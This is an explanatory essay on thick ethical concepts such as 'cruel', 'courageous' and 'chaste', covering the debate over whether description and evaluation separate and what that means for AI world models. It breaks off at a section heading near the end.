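# Thick concepts and the separation of world-modeling from values

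## What are thick concepts, and what would separating world-modeling from values mean?

Using a thick concept, such as cruel or courageous, normally involves both evaluation and substantial non-evaluative description. Calling someone courageous usually praises them and also conveys that they faced some danger. Philosophers contrast thick concepts with thin ones, such as good, bad, right and wrong, which involve evaluation with little or no description. Since the 1950s they have disagreed about whether the two aspects of a thick concept can be separated. The answer matters for describing and predicting human affairs, because people constantly use thick concepts to classify one another's conduct. If the aspects cannot be separated, an agent may be unable to describe or predict people accurately without some grasp of human values, and may even have to adopt some of those values. The same question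 arises for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn about people from human writing.

Suppose a man presses his thumb hard against a dog's broken leg, and the dog yelps. That sentence describes a movement and its effect. If we know he did it to hear the dog yelp, we might call him cruel or say that what he did was wrong. "Wrong" condemns the act but conveys almost nothing else about it, since breaking a promise can also be wrong. "Cruel" condemns it too, but also implies that somebody suffered and that the man either wanted the suffering or did not care about it. A vet feeling for the fracture might make the same movement and cause the same yelp, but nobody would call the vet cruel.

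The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. The extension of "cruel" includes the man's act but not the vet's. A thick concept also has an evaluative point, which is what people commend or condemn when they use it and why they want to single it out. People who care about suffering and how others respond to it have a reason to keep a word for acts like the man's.

Thick concepts also occur outside ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* (revised by Pekka Väyrynen in 2025) lists practical ones such as shrewd, epistemic ones (to do with knowledge and belief) such as gullible, and aesthetic ones such as banal. Simon Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation* (2017) gives the example of a cliff edge. Telling a walker that it would be wrong, in the sense of imprudent, to go along the edge only gives them a reason to stay away. Calling the edge dangerous gives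 that reason and also suggests what it is like, perhaps high and crumbling.

### Origins of the term

The distinction between thin and thick terms predates those names. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare separated primarily evaluative words from secondarily evaluative ones, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* notes that he later identified these with thin and thick terms respectively. Hare was a prescriptivist, meaning he thought evaluative language works by prescribing conduct, somewhat as commands do. In a seminar they ran at Oxford in the late 1950s, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch questioned his prescriptivism and, more broadly, the sharp line that many philosophers of the time drew between facts and values.

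The label came from Bernard Williams. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he wrote of "thicker" ethical notions such as treachery, promise, brutality and courage, "which seem to express a union of fact and value". Kirchin reports that Williams named the Foot–Murdoch seminar among his inspirations, and notes that the phrase "thin concept" never appears in the book.

Williams seems to have taken the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who wrote of "thick description", and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who took up Ryle's phrase. *The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz 1973) retells Ryle's example. Two boys rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but a camera would record the same movement. It would also record that movement if a third boy parodied the wink, or practised his parody before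 a mirror. A thin description reports only the contracting eyelid, while a thick description reports what the boy is up to, which requires knowing his intentions and the public code that makes a wink a signal. Geertz argued that ethnography, the anthropologist's description of how a people live, consists of thick description.

A thick description in this sense need not be evaluative. "He winked" is thick but neutral. "He pressed the leg in order to hear the dog yelp" also seems neutral, though it describes much more than the movement of a thumb. Anyone trying to state the descriptive side of "cruel" in neutral terms can therefore draw on intentions, beliefs and social codes as well as bodily movements. Thick concepts resemble the thick descriptions of Ryle and Geertz mainly in being tied to a culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of "chaste", which has a role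 in a certain kind of sexual morality, and "noble", which has a point in a certain kind of honour culture. A society without that morality or culture might lack the corresponding concept.

### World-guided and action-guiding

Williams described the application of thick concepts as both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". It is action-guiding because someone often has a reason to act when a thick concept applies, though other reasons may outweigh it. It is world-guided because people can apply the concept rightly or wrongly, and those who have acquired it can agree about a new case, even if some disputes at the margin never end. A. W. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection*, illustrates both features with infidelity. To accuse someone of infidelity is partly to evaluate what happened, but the accusation is open to correction if it turns out that the person didn't break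 any relevant agreement.

This describes infidelity and brutality well, but it has a problem as a definition of thick concepts, because good may fit it too. In *What are Thick Concepts?*, Matti Eklund (2011) asks why the application of good should not also depend on what the world is like. Moral realists, who believe in objective values, think it does. Specifying that thick concepts depend on the world's descriptive features does not help much, because a philosopher who thinks that goodness simply is pleasure will say that good depends on those features too.

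Other definitions fail in a similar way. Allan Gibbard suggested, as a first rough account, that a thick term praises or condemns an action as having a certain property. Eklund objects that the thin term "good" also fits this account, since it praises an action as having the property of being good. Jonathan Dancy tied each thick concept to a property and an attitude that one can describe only in terms of each other. The property is that of meriting the attitude, and the attitude is the one appropriate to the property. Goodness and approval might well be related in the same way. Eklund concludes that if thick concepts have a special link to the descriptive, it must be to descriptive concepts rather than to descriptive properties, since even a thin concept may stand for a descriptive property.

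T. M. Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, doubts that empirical content is what makes a concept thick. Following Samuel Scheffler, he observes that moral theories also use concepts with plenty of empirical content, such as well-being, consent and privacy, so the contrast is at most one of degree. Scanlon suggests that thick concepts are thick because the evaluative outlook behind them is rich, and that their greater empirical content is a consequence. This idea is attractive, but it conflicts with Hare's account. As Williams explains that account, everything specific about a thick term lies in its descriptive part, and the evaluative part is an all-purpose "ought".

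"Descriptive" is also hard to define. Defining descriptive words as those that state facts, and evaluative words as those that do something else, would take a side between cognitivists, who hold that evaluative judgements are beliefs and so can be true or false, and non-cognitivists, who hold that they mainly express attitudes such as approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy falls back on Frank Jackson's suggestion of listing the terms that people would generally place on the "is" side of the is-ought line and counting the rest as evaluative. Even then, it may be vague whether "honest" belongs on the list.

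On a cautious definition, therefore, using a thick concept normally involves both evaluation and description, whether the evaluation is part of the word's meaning or only of how people use it. The drawback is that this definition covers a rather mixed class. It arguably includes "good knife" and "jerk", although many philosophers doubt that either works the way "cruel" does.

### Separability and Inseparability

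Separability is the view that the descriptive and evaluative aspects of a thick concept are distinct components that can in principle be disentangled. In Hare's classic version, the description settles which things the word applies to, and an attached prescription supplies all of the evaluation. "Cruel" would then mean something like "willingly causes suffering, and one ought not to do that". A Separabilist need not be a prescriptivist or any other kind of non-cognitivist. Some hold that the evaluative component, for instance that the act is bad in a certain way, can be true or false. A Separabilist also need not produce a satisfactory analysis of "cruel" in English, since the components might be distinct even if no actual language has the words to state them separately.

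Inseparability is the view that a thick concept is an irreducible fusion of description and evaluation. On this view, the rough formula for "cruel" is the wrong kind of account, because the concept has no separate descriptive and evaluative parts to list. Many who hold the view draw on John McDowell's argument about whether an outsider could learn to apply a thick concept without grasping its evaluative point. Some of them are uneasy with the word "fusion". Kirchin worries that it suggests two ingredients mixed together, and he prefers to say that thick concepts are evaluative through and through, just as thin ones are, only more specific.

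Hume's is-ought gap is the claim that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely non-evaluative premises. For example, "a splint will ease the dog's pain" does not imply that anyone ought to fit the splint, unless we add the premise that one ought to ease pain.

This is a gap between representations, meaning kinds of sentence or thought. A gap between properties would be a gap in the world itself, with values on one side and non-evaluative features on the other. The first gap can exist without the second. Water and H2O are the same stuff, yet people thought about water for thousands of years without thinking of it as H2O. Similarly, cruelty might be nothing more than certain facts about pain and motive, even if the thought that an act was cruel is different from any thought about pain and motive. A gap between representations is also compatible with properties that are thick in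 their own right, with no separable evaluative part. An agent's picture of the world is made up of representations, so the gap between representations bears most directly on whether that picture can be free of values.

### Values in a world model

A world model is the internal representation of how things are and what will happen that an agent uses to make predictions. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A language model is a program, in practice a very large neural network, that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers first pretrain it by repeatedly adjusting the network's numerical parameters until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across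 an enormous body of writing. They then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples or with rewards for good answers, so that it follows instructions, declines certain requests or solves harder problems.

The claim that an agent "has values in its world model" is ambiguous, as a human example shows. Suppose a historian studies an officer corps whose members fought duels over their honour. Given the details of a quarrel in an unfamiliar regiment, the historian can tell that the officers would have thought it dishonourable to refuse the challenge, but not to ignore an insult from a drunken stable boy. The historian therefore *tracks* the concept, in the sense of sorting cases correctly. The historian may also *understand* its evaluative point, and see how much a man's standing among his equals mattered to him and what the others despised in a refusal. An officer who lies awake ashamed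 of having let an insult pass, and sends a challenge in the morning, is *moved* by the concept. The historian may track and understand it without being moved by it.

Being moved by a thick concept does not guarantee that someone will apply it correctly. A hot-headed young officer may care about honour more than anyone and still misjudge when it is at stake, challenging people over remarks that his seniors consider harmless.

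It is harder to say whether tracking requires understanding, and anthropologists have had a similar dispute. Geertz describes a school that took a culture to consist of whatever a person must know or believe to behave acceptably to its members. On this view, describing a culture meant writing rules that would let an outsider pass for a native. Anthropologists then argued over whether such rules captured what the natives really thought or were "merely clever simulations" of it. Perfect rules would be enough for tracking, but a person who followed them might or might not understand anything about why the natives made the distinctions they did.

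Williams held that an observer can come to "understand and anticipate the use of the concept" without sharing the values of the people who use it. The observer can report their judgements and even join in their discussions, though the concept may never really be the observer's own. But Williams thought the observer must grasp the concept's evaluative point in imagination, and cannot treat the concept as a strange way of dividing up neutral features of the world. The observer need not be moved by that evaluative point. Kirchin argues that if anthropologists had to hold sincerely the views of the people they study, many of their investigations might be impossible.

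The same ambiguity affects claims about language models. A model might label stories as cruel or not cruel as human readers would. It might represent what people condemn in cruelty well enough to predict what they would say about a kind of act nobody has tried yet. It might also avoid being cruel when it acts for a user. Evidence for any one of these is not by itself evidence for the others.

Separating world-modeling from values could mean two things. On the more ambitious reading, an agent could track thick concepts accurately without grasping their evaluative point. On the more modest reading, the agent would need to grasp that point but could remain unmoved by it. Inseparability, if true, threatens the ambitious reading far more than the modest one. Williams rejected Hare's analysis, but his observer still understands a community's values without living by them.

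## Can a thick concept be analysed into a description and an evaluation?

If Separability is true, a thick concept has distinct parts, and we can ask what they are and how they fit together. Several philosophers have tried to answer by analysing thick concepts into a description and one or more thin evaluations such as "good" or "bad". It is hard to connect the parts closely enough without connecting them too closely. An argument that Philippa Foot gave in 1958 would connect them very closely.

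### Foot's argument from "rude"

Foot argued against the idea that ethical arguments can always break down because nothing objective settles whether an ethical word applies. Her example was "rude". The word expresses disapproval, but Foot said it applies only to behaviour that causes offence by indicating lack of respect. She thought nobody could accept that a remark caused offence in this way and still deny that it was rude. If someone did deny it, she wrote, "we shall stare, and ask him what sort of behavior is rude". Her inference seems to cross Hume's is-ought gap, because it moves from a premise that looks purely descriptive to a conclusion that expresses disapproval.

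Hare replied in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) by applying the same inference to an ethnic slur. If Foot were right, "he is a native of Germany" should entail "he is a Kraut", and anyone who accepted the first statement would have to despise him. Slurs may not be evaluative in the way that thick terms are, but Eklund makes the same point with "lewd". Suppose, to simplify, that the descriptive part of "lewd" is "an overt display of sexuality". By Foot's reasoning, a dance that is an overt display of sexuality is lewd, and therefore bad in some respect. But someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display can accept the description and reject the condemnation without contradicting herself.

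The description therefore does not entail the condemnation, but this leaves open which step in the inference fails. Perhaps a dance is not lewd unless something is bad about it, or perhaps the dance is lewd and the condemnation comes only from how people use the word. A comparison from Foot supports the second possibility. Someone who dislikes the word "prune" may insist on saying "dried plum", but they are still eating a prune.

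Eklund asks whether the offence in Foot's description of rudeness has to be actual or justifiable. If actual offence is enough, a waiter is rude whenever a pompous customer takes his friendliness for disrespect. If the offence must be justifiable, the premise is already evaluative, so the inference doesn't go from a pure description to an evaluation. Eklund still thinks a good theory should explain why the argument is so tempting. If we hear that a guest spat in his host's soup, it seems to follow that he was rude, even if we cannot say what all rude acts have in common. "Murder" is different, because inferring "murder" from a neutral account of a killing seems no easier than inferring "wrongful killing".

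Foot also conceded that someone might reject the whole practice of praising and blaming people as polite or rude, and that arguments with such a person about rudeness "would not so much break down as never begin". Eklund points out that this concession allows a form of breakdown after all, since people can disagree about whether to take part in the practice.

### From conjunction to explanation

Three people face serious danger. A rescuer swims into heavy surf to reach a drowning child. A stuntman jumps a motorcycle across a gorge from an untested ramp to win a small bet. A soldier holds a bridge alone under fire so that his army can carry its loot home. Most people would call the rescuer courageous and the stuntman reckless, but might disagree about the soldier.

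The simplest analysis of "courageous" is that the act involves facing serious danger and is good. This covers the rescuer and leaves out the stuntman. But if the noise of the stuntman's motorcycle frightened a bear away from some campers, his jump would be both dangerous and good, and it still wouldn't be courageous. The goodness has to be connected to the danger. Another analysis is that the act involves facing serious danger and is *therefore* good, but then danger is enough to make an act good, so the stuntman and the soldier both count as courageous. The description alone would then determine which acts are courageous, and anyone who could recognise danger could apply the concept without evaluating anything.

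Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, defend Separability but accept that analyses of this sort fail for concepts of virtue and vice. They attribute such analyses to Hare, Charles Stevenson and Simon Blackburn, all non-cognitivists. This sort of analysis may suit slurs, where the description picks out a nationality and the evaluation adds contempt for it. Kirchin quotes a later passage in which Blackburn says that, as far as he knows, nobody now thinks it fits "cruel" or "courageous". Blackburn's example there is "pig-headed". A pig-headed person stands unduly firm against other people's arguments, and people will disagree about when firmness becomes undue. The firmness and the criticism are still distinct, but both are needed to settle who is pig-headed.

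Stephan Burton had already proposed a looser connection in 1992. On his analysis, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to courage, a courageous act is good in some respect because of a *particular instance* of standing firm at great personal risk. The rescuer's persistence makes her act good and the stuntman's does not, although both fit the description. Applying the concept therefore requires judging in each case whether taking the risk makes the act good. Someone who admires steadfastness even in a looter will call the soldier's act courageous, while someone who thinks it only makes him a more effective looter will not.

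Burton's formula doesn't explain why one instance makes an act good and another does not. That depends on further circumstances outside the word's meaning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Väyrynen asks whether we could identify these circumstances without already understanding courage. If we couldn't, the analysis would be circular. Elstein and Hurka object for a different reason. They read Burton as denying that any narrower property is common to all and only the instances that make an act good. They want to keep the principle that if certain properties make one act good, they make any other act that has them good too.

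### Elstein and Hurka's two patterns

Elstein and Hurka offer two patterns of analysis. In one, the description specifies only a general type of property and leaves open which properties of that type matter. Their example is "distributively just", which means roughly:

- x is good;
- x has certain properties, which the definition does not name, that belong to distributions as distributions;
- those properties make any distribution that has them good.

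This definition rules out some uses of the term. Helping a stranger is not distributively just, because it isn't a distribution, and the generosity of the people who brought about a distribution is not enough to make it just. But the definition does not settle whether a just distribution gives people equal shares or shares in proportion to merit. An egalitarian and a believer in merit can therefore share the concept and still disagree about which distributions are just. To find out, they must determine which properties make a distribution good.

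Jonathan Dancy had objected to a similar analysis by Allan Gibbard. He argued that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some term, so the descriptive part of a thick concept could always stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka agree that the descriptive part of "distributively just" has its own extension, but that extension includes every distribution, however unjust.

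The same pattern would give us only a vague account of courage. It would say that some unnamed property to do with facing risk makes an act good, without suggesting why the rescuer's risk has that property and the stuntman's lacks it. Elstein and Hurka therefore use a different pattern for most virtues and vices, with a further evaluation inside the description. "Courageous" then means roughly:

- x is good;
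- in doing x, the agent accepts harm, or a risk of harm, for the sake of goods that outweigh the evil of that harm;
- this feature makes any act that has it good.

The requirement that x be good is a *global* evaluation, because it applies to everything that falls under the concept. The comparison of goods and evils is an *embedded* evaluation. It concerns what the agent hopes to achieve and what she may suffer, and we can make it without having the concept of courage. For instance, if the child's life is worth saving, that is also a reason for the town to pay for a lifeguard.

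On this analysis, the rescuer is courageous if the good of saving the child outweighs the harm she risks. The stuntman is foolhardy because a small bet is not worth his life. He is like the man in one of Elstein and Hurka's examples who resists a robber demanding "A nickel or your life". Their example of courage is the Spartans who died at Thermopylae to protect Greek civilisation from the Persians. People can also disagree about the embedded evaluation. If someone sacrifices her career in a protest that will achieve nothing, people who value symbolic acts may call her courageous, while people who think only results matter will call her foolhardy.

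The soldier is harder to classify. Looting is not a good goal, so he is not courageous if the goal must really be good. But suppose his officers told him he was protecting a hospital, and he had no reason to doubt them. Elstein and Hurka think the concept of courage leaves open whether the goal must in fact be good or whether a non-culpable belief that it is good is enough. They would therefore combine the two patterns, leaving part of the description unspecified and embedding an evaluation in it. Deciding whether the soldier's belief was culpable would require another evaluation.

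A soldier who knows about the loot and wants his share doesn't count as brave on either version of the analysis, yet many people would still call him brave, if only grudgingly. A defender of the analysis could say that they are thinking of some other good, such as the safety of his comrades, or that they only mean he is fearless. But this is unlikely to be true of everyone who admires an enemy's courage.

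Embedded evaluations also help to analyse "cruel". Hilary Putnam had argued that "causes deep suffering" cannot be its descriptive part. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused great pain but were not normally cruel, while someone who debauches a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka exclude the surgeons by requiring that a cruel person desire the pain for its own sake or be indifferent to it. To include the debaucher, they replace "pain" with "evil", since wasting a great talent is an evil or deprives someone of a great good. Anyone who applies the concept must then have some idea of what counts as an evil.

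### Kyle's Expansion View

Brent Kyle's Expansion View (2020) does not rely on the claim that one part of a thick concept explains another. Kyle starts from sentences such as "Chuck is ready", which can mean that Chuck is ready to party or ready for work. These longer meanings are expanded contents of "ready", and Kyle suggests that thick concepts are likewise expanded contents of thin terms. On this view, "admirable" is "worthy" expanded to "worthy of admiration", and "courageous" is "true" expanded to something like "true to a good cause despite risk".

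To apply this version of "courageous", we have to judge whether the cause is good. The rescuer has a good cause, while the stuntman and the soldier do not. But Väyrynen objects that many reckless acts also fit the formula. Suppose the stuntman jumps to raise money for a children's hospital, when a sponsored walk would have raised just as much. He is true to a good cause despite the risk, but he is still reckless.

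Elstein and Hurka's formula also has trouble with this case, because the money might do more good than the stuntman's death would do harm. Their underlying idea, that accepting harm is courageous when the reasons for doing so outweigh the reasons against, handles it better, since being able to do a sponsored walk instead is a strong reason against jumping a gorge. Elstein and Hurka offer their formulas only as sketches, and Kyle's are rough approximations, so a counterexample to one of them does not refute the general approach.

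### Irreducibly thick concepts

Inseparabilists can agree that courage requires danger and a good cause, but they deny that the concept of courage contains these as components. Dancy points out that being a horse entails not being a wombat, although not being a wombat is not part of what "horse" means. Courage might similarly entail something about danger and goodness without being a compound of the two.

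An Inseparabilist might also argue that the embedded evaluations depend on the thick concepts they are supposed to explain. Elstein and Hurka discuss this reply using integrity, which they analyse as sticking to a significantly good goal despite temptations. The Inseparabilist might say that we can't tell whether a goal is good in the relevant way until we have judged whether sticking to it shows integrity. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible, because someone could then know that a goal was worth dying for without knowing whether it was worth sticking to. It would also be a coincidence that the Spartans, who showed courage in fighting, would have shown integrity in refusing a bribe to leave, whereas there is no coincidence if the same good explains both judgements.

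Kirchin's main worry is that thick concepts are flexible. Elegance may improve one poem, make no difference to another and ruin a third that needed to sound raw. To fit "elegant" into Elstein and Hurka's pattern, we would have to replace "good" with "good or bad or neutral", and the formula would then give little guidance about when the word applies. Kirchin suspects that we could not tell how the descriptions and evaluations combine unless we already understood the concept. This suspicion is reasonable for "elegant" but weaker for "courageous" or "just", which express praise much more consistently. *Thick Evaluation, by Simon Kirchin*, a review of his book in the journal *Mind*, notes that he does not claim to have a conclusive argument.

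Inseparabilists also have to explain how a concept with no separate parts can be both descriptive and evaluative. If "descriptive" just means "non-evaluative", nothing can be wholly both. They need to say what "cruel" shares with "red" and what it shares with "wrong". The comparison with "red" is easier, since both words can pick out a property and "cruel" has non-evaluative implications, for example about motives. There are several competing accounts of what "cruel" shares with "wrong".

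Dancy answers that thick and thin concepts have practical relevance in their own right. Water matters to what we should do only because of something else, such as thirst, whereas we expect courage to matter without further explanation. Someone who fully understands courage must therefore be able to tell both when the concept applies and what difference it makes in a particular case. But some philosophers, including Williams, hold that nothing gives a person a reason to act unless it is suitably related to that person's motivations. On their view, courage, like water, matters only because of something else. It is also doubtful that lewdness has practical relevance for people who reject the sexual morality behind the concept.

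Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare the relation between "brutal" and "bad" to the relation between "red" and "coloured". Red is a way of being coloured, but we can't define it as coloured plus some further feature, because the only feature that would do is redness itself. Brutality might likewise be a way of being bad that we can't break down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* gives two reasons to doubt the comparison. Nothing can be red and yellow all over, but an act can be both selfish and brutal. And red things are always coloured, whereas rudeness isn't always bad, since a situation sometimes calls for it.

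Debbie Roberts counts a concept as evaluative if it ascribes an evaluative property, and she takes such properties to be intrinsically linked to human concerns and purposes. Various lower-level features can each give something such a property, but none guarantees it, because other conditions must also hold. Cruelty seems to fit this account, since both teasing and kicking can be cruel and neither always is. But evolutionary fitness also seems to fit, even though it isn't evaluative in the relevant sense. It matters to human concerns, organisms achieve it in many different ways, and accidents can interfere with it.

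Kirchin defends a "liberal" view of evaluation, on which a concept can be evaluative even when the person using it takes no positive or negative stance. "Grotesque" and "macabre" then count as evaluative, and Kirchin suggests that "similar" and "relevant" might too. This fits his claim that thick concepts are simply more specific than thin ones. But the view makes it very unclear which concepts are evaluative, and it weakens the connection between calling an act brutal and thinking it bad. None of these accounts yet explains the two sides of a thick concept as simply as Separability does, though a simple explanation could still be wrong.

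### Criticising "cute"

Blackburn also has a moral argument for Separability. When people call a grown woman cute, he says, they are reacting to an infantile, unthreatening appearance, the men with admiration or desire and the women with envy or emulation. To say what is wrong with this, a critic must distinguish the appearance from the reaction. If cuteness were indivisible, we could only say that some people perceive it and respond to it while others do not. Blackburn thinks that would leave us unable to criticise the people who respond this way.

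Väyrynen suggests in reply that an Inseparabilist can accept that calling a woman cute implies something about a childlike and unthreatening appearance, as long as this isn't all that the concept describes. A critic can then argue that no feature of that sort makes admiration or envy an appropriate response to an adult. This reply seems right, because criticising a reaction requires some idea of what people are reacting to, but not a complete neutral definition of it. However, Inseparabilists would still have to fit this criticism into their account of how "cute" is evaluative.

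### Separability without a descriptive twin

Descriptive Equivalence is the claim that every thick concept has a purely descriptive twin that someone could grasp, meaning a non-evaluative description with the same extension. Hare's analysis requires this claim, but those of Burton, Elstein and Hurka, and Kyle do not. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, someone who had mastered only the non-evaluative part of "courageous" would know to look for people accepting harm or risk for the sake of something. But she couldn't separate a courageous rescuer from a stuntman without some view about which goals were worth the danger. John McDowell's argument that an outsider could not learn to apply a thick concept from a neutral description is therefore compatible with Separability.

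Elstein and Hurka think that some property is common to all and only the distributions that are just. But the meaning of "just" does not identify that property, and finding it requires evaluation. They also distinguish a term's actual extension from the extension a community intends. We would have to know which goals are good to know which acts really are courageous. But we could predict which acts the Spartans would call courageous by knowing only which goals they thought good, even if we thought Sparta was not worth defending.

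Inseparabilists usually deny that thick concepts have descriptive twins, but they could consistently accept them. "Chaste" and some complicated neutral description might have the same extension although neither contains the other, as with "water" and "H2O". So a proof that thick concepts lack descriptive twins would not settle whether Separability or Inseparability is true.

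## Is the evaluation part of what thick words mean or only of how they are used?

Most Separabilists and all Inseparabilists assume that the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning. But someone who calls a dance lewd might convey disapproval even if the word itself doesn't express it, just as someone who says "it's cold in here" might convey that she wants the window shut. If so, people who see nothing wrong with sexual display could still say something true by calling the dance lewd, though they might mislead their listeners.

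If disapproval is part of a thick word's meaning, people can't use the word without disapproval unless they give it a new sense. Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, imagines a bully who fails to grasp the condemnation when his victims' parents call bullying cruel. If condemnation is part of what "cruel" means, the bully doesn't fully understand the word, but if the condemnation comes only from how people use the word, he may understand it and simply be a bad person.

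### Five accounts of "chaste"

"Chaste" is a useful example because many people reject the sexual morality behind it. Someone who says "Isolde is chaste" normally conveys that Isolde shows a certain sexual restraint and that this restraint is good. There are at least five accounts of how the sentence conveys this evaluation.

On the Semantic View, "Isolde is chaste" is true only if her restraint is good in some way. Calling her chaste while denying that her restraint is good in any way would be a contradiction, like calling a man a married bachelor. But "Isolde isn't chaste" should not imply that restraint is good, since it only denies that she meets the conditions for being chaste.

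On a second account, the evaluation is a presupposition. Someone who says "I don't regret being a member of the Communist Party" takes for granted that they were a member. Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic think thick terms work the same way, so that someone who says "Isolde is chaste" asserts that she shows restraint and takes for granted that restraint is good. Presuppositions usually remain when a sentence is negated or turned into a question. Someone who asks "Do you regret being a member?" also takes the membership for granted.

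A third account is that the evaluation is what the philosopher H. P. Grice called a conventional implicature. "Shaq is tall but agile" is true whenever "Shaq is tall and agile" is true, but the word "but" adds that his agility is surprising. Perhaps "chaste" adds praise in the same way. This account also predicts that the praise will survive in negations and questions, and that some neutral word could replace "chaste" as "and" can replace "but".

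The other two accounts are pragmatic, meaning they explain the praise by how people converse rather than by the word's conventional meaning. One appeals to conversational implicature. If someone asks a friend whether she is coming to a party and she says "I have to work", he will conclude that she isn't. But she can add "I don't mean that I won't come" without contradicting herself. If "chaste" conveys praise in this way, a speaker should be able to cancel the praise just as easily.

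Väyrynen defends the other pragmatic account, the Not-At-Issue View, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013). As he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who calls Rihanna's show lewd is mainly trying to classify the show. The disapproval is in the background, because everyone knows that people who use the word mostly disapprove of what they apply it to. The disapproval should still come across when the sentence is negated or turned into a question, and flatly denying it should sound odd. But speakers who have made clear that they don't share the disapproval should be able to set it aside.

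| Account | Is it odd to say "Isolde is chaste, and not good in any way for it"? | Does "Isolde isn't chaste" still convey that restraint is good? | Can a speaker set the praise aside indirectly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic View | Yes | No | No |
| Presupposition | Yes | Yes | Only if the presupposition comes from the conversation, not the word |
| Conventional implicature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conversational implicature | No | Mostly no | Yes |
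| Not-At-Issue View | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Direct denial

"It was cruel to press the dog's broken leg, and it wasn't bad in any way" sounds contradictory. To most people, so does "Isolde is chaste, but I'm not saying that's good in any way". These judgements are strong evidence against the conversational implicature account but are compatible with the other four accounts.

Brent Kyle, who also proposed the Expansion View, builds on this evidence in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* (2013). He points out that "Nancy is generous, and she's good in a way" sounds redundant. The Semantic View easily explains this, because on that view the first half entails the second. Conventional implicatures don't generally produce this redundancy. For example, "Even Bill passed the test, and he was among the least likely" sounds fine, although "even" already suggests that Bill was unlikely to pass.

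Kyle gives an example against the view that the evaluation is a presupposition. Bob admires Nancy for being careful with her money. He says she is neither generous nor selfish, and he doesn't seem to take it for granted that giving freely is good. But if his friend Sue replies that Nancy is generous and not good in any way, her reply still sounds wrong, so the oddity can't depend on a presupposition that Bob and Sue share.

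Not everyone would find Sue's reply odd. Ebenezer Scrooge, who thinks generosity is worthless, could call Nancy generous and add that she isn't good in any way. Kyle answers that "good in a way" depends on context. A bus station clerk can truly say that there isn't any way to get to New Haven if no bus goes there, even though one could drive. Similarly, generosity may not count as a way of being good in a conversation with Scrooge. This reply is coherent, but it makes the Semantic View harder to test, because Kyle uses the sentences that sound odd to decide which contexts the view covers.

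Some philosophers argue against the Semantic View by citing words that seem to express approval in some uses and disapproval in others. Blackburn notes that "frugal" is a criticism of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality, and Hare imagined someone for whom the cruelty of an act was "just what made it such fun". Väyrynen thinks such examples can't settle the question, because the speaker might mean something that the word does not, or the word's meaning might allow different evaluations in different contexts.

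### Negations, questions and conditionals

People who object to the values behind "chaste" don't like to say "Isolde is chaste". They are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste", "Is Isolde chaste?" or "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan". A speaker who uses one of the last three sentences isn't claiming that she is chaste, so on the Semantic View they shouldn't be implying that restraint is good. The reluctance seems to favour the Not-At-Issue View and the presupposition and conventional implicature accounts. This test is harder to run with "cruel", because hardly anyone objects to condemning cruelty.

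Kyle explains why people who reject the whole scale from chaste to unchaste are reluctant to say even "Isolde isn't chaste." "Smith is not happy" usually suggests that Smith is unhappy, which is more than it literally says. "Isolde isn't chaste" likewise suggests that she is unchaste, which these people don't want to say. Their willingness to say that someone is neither chaste nor unchaste supports this explanation. Questions and conditionals need a different explanation. If the Semantic View is true, people who see nothing good in sexual restraint must think that nobody is chaste, so they won't want to treat it as an open question whether Isolde is.

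In *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents* (2024), Felka and Franzén offer a single explanation based on Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. Someone who thought that nobody was bad for being sexually overt could say "there are no lewd people". A speaker who says only that Mick isn't lewd therefore suggests that other people are. The same reasoning covers "perhaps Mick is lewd" and, with small changes, conditionals.

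So the test is less decisive than it first seems. Väyrynen can still appeal to Grice's Razor, which favours explaining something by general rules of conversation over adding it to the meanings of particular words. Kyle's account adds an evaluation to the meaning of each thick word and also needs two conversational mechanisms. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rival explanations may be less simple than they look, since it isn't obvious that "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?" convey the same evaluation.

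### Setting the evaluation aside

The best evidence for the Not-At-Issue View comes from speakers who don't deny the evaluation outright. A speaker could say that it is accurate and neutral to call Isolde chaste, whether or not chastity is good. Eklund gives the example of someone who enjoyed a carnival but complains, "It just wasn't lewd. I hope it'll be lewd next year." This speaker doesn't think that a lewd carnival would be worse.

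If these sentences are acceptable and literal, they are a problem for the Semantic View. They are also a problem for the view that the evaluation is a conventional implicature, because "whether or not it's surprising that Shaq is agile, he is tall but agile" sounds wrong. Slurs don't seem to allow this construction either, since it sounds much worse to say that, whether or not it's a bad thing, "Kraut" is an accurate and neutral word for Hans.

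A defender of the Semantic View can reply that the speaker is using "chaste" or "lewd" in a non-literal sense, as if in inverted commas. Eklund discusses a more radical possibility, that these words have inconsistent meanings. "Chaste" might entail that something is good even though the people it applies to are not good in any way. Not everyone finds the test sentences acceptable, especially without a suitable context.

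This treatment is harder to apply to "cruel" than to "chaste". "Whether or not it's a bad thing, the man who hurt the dog was cruel" is hard to hear as neutral. Väyrynen could explain this by saying that few people are neutral about cruelty. But "cruel" might instead have an evaluative meaning while "chaste" does not, and the tests don't rule this out.

### "I find Mick lewd"

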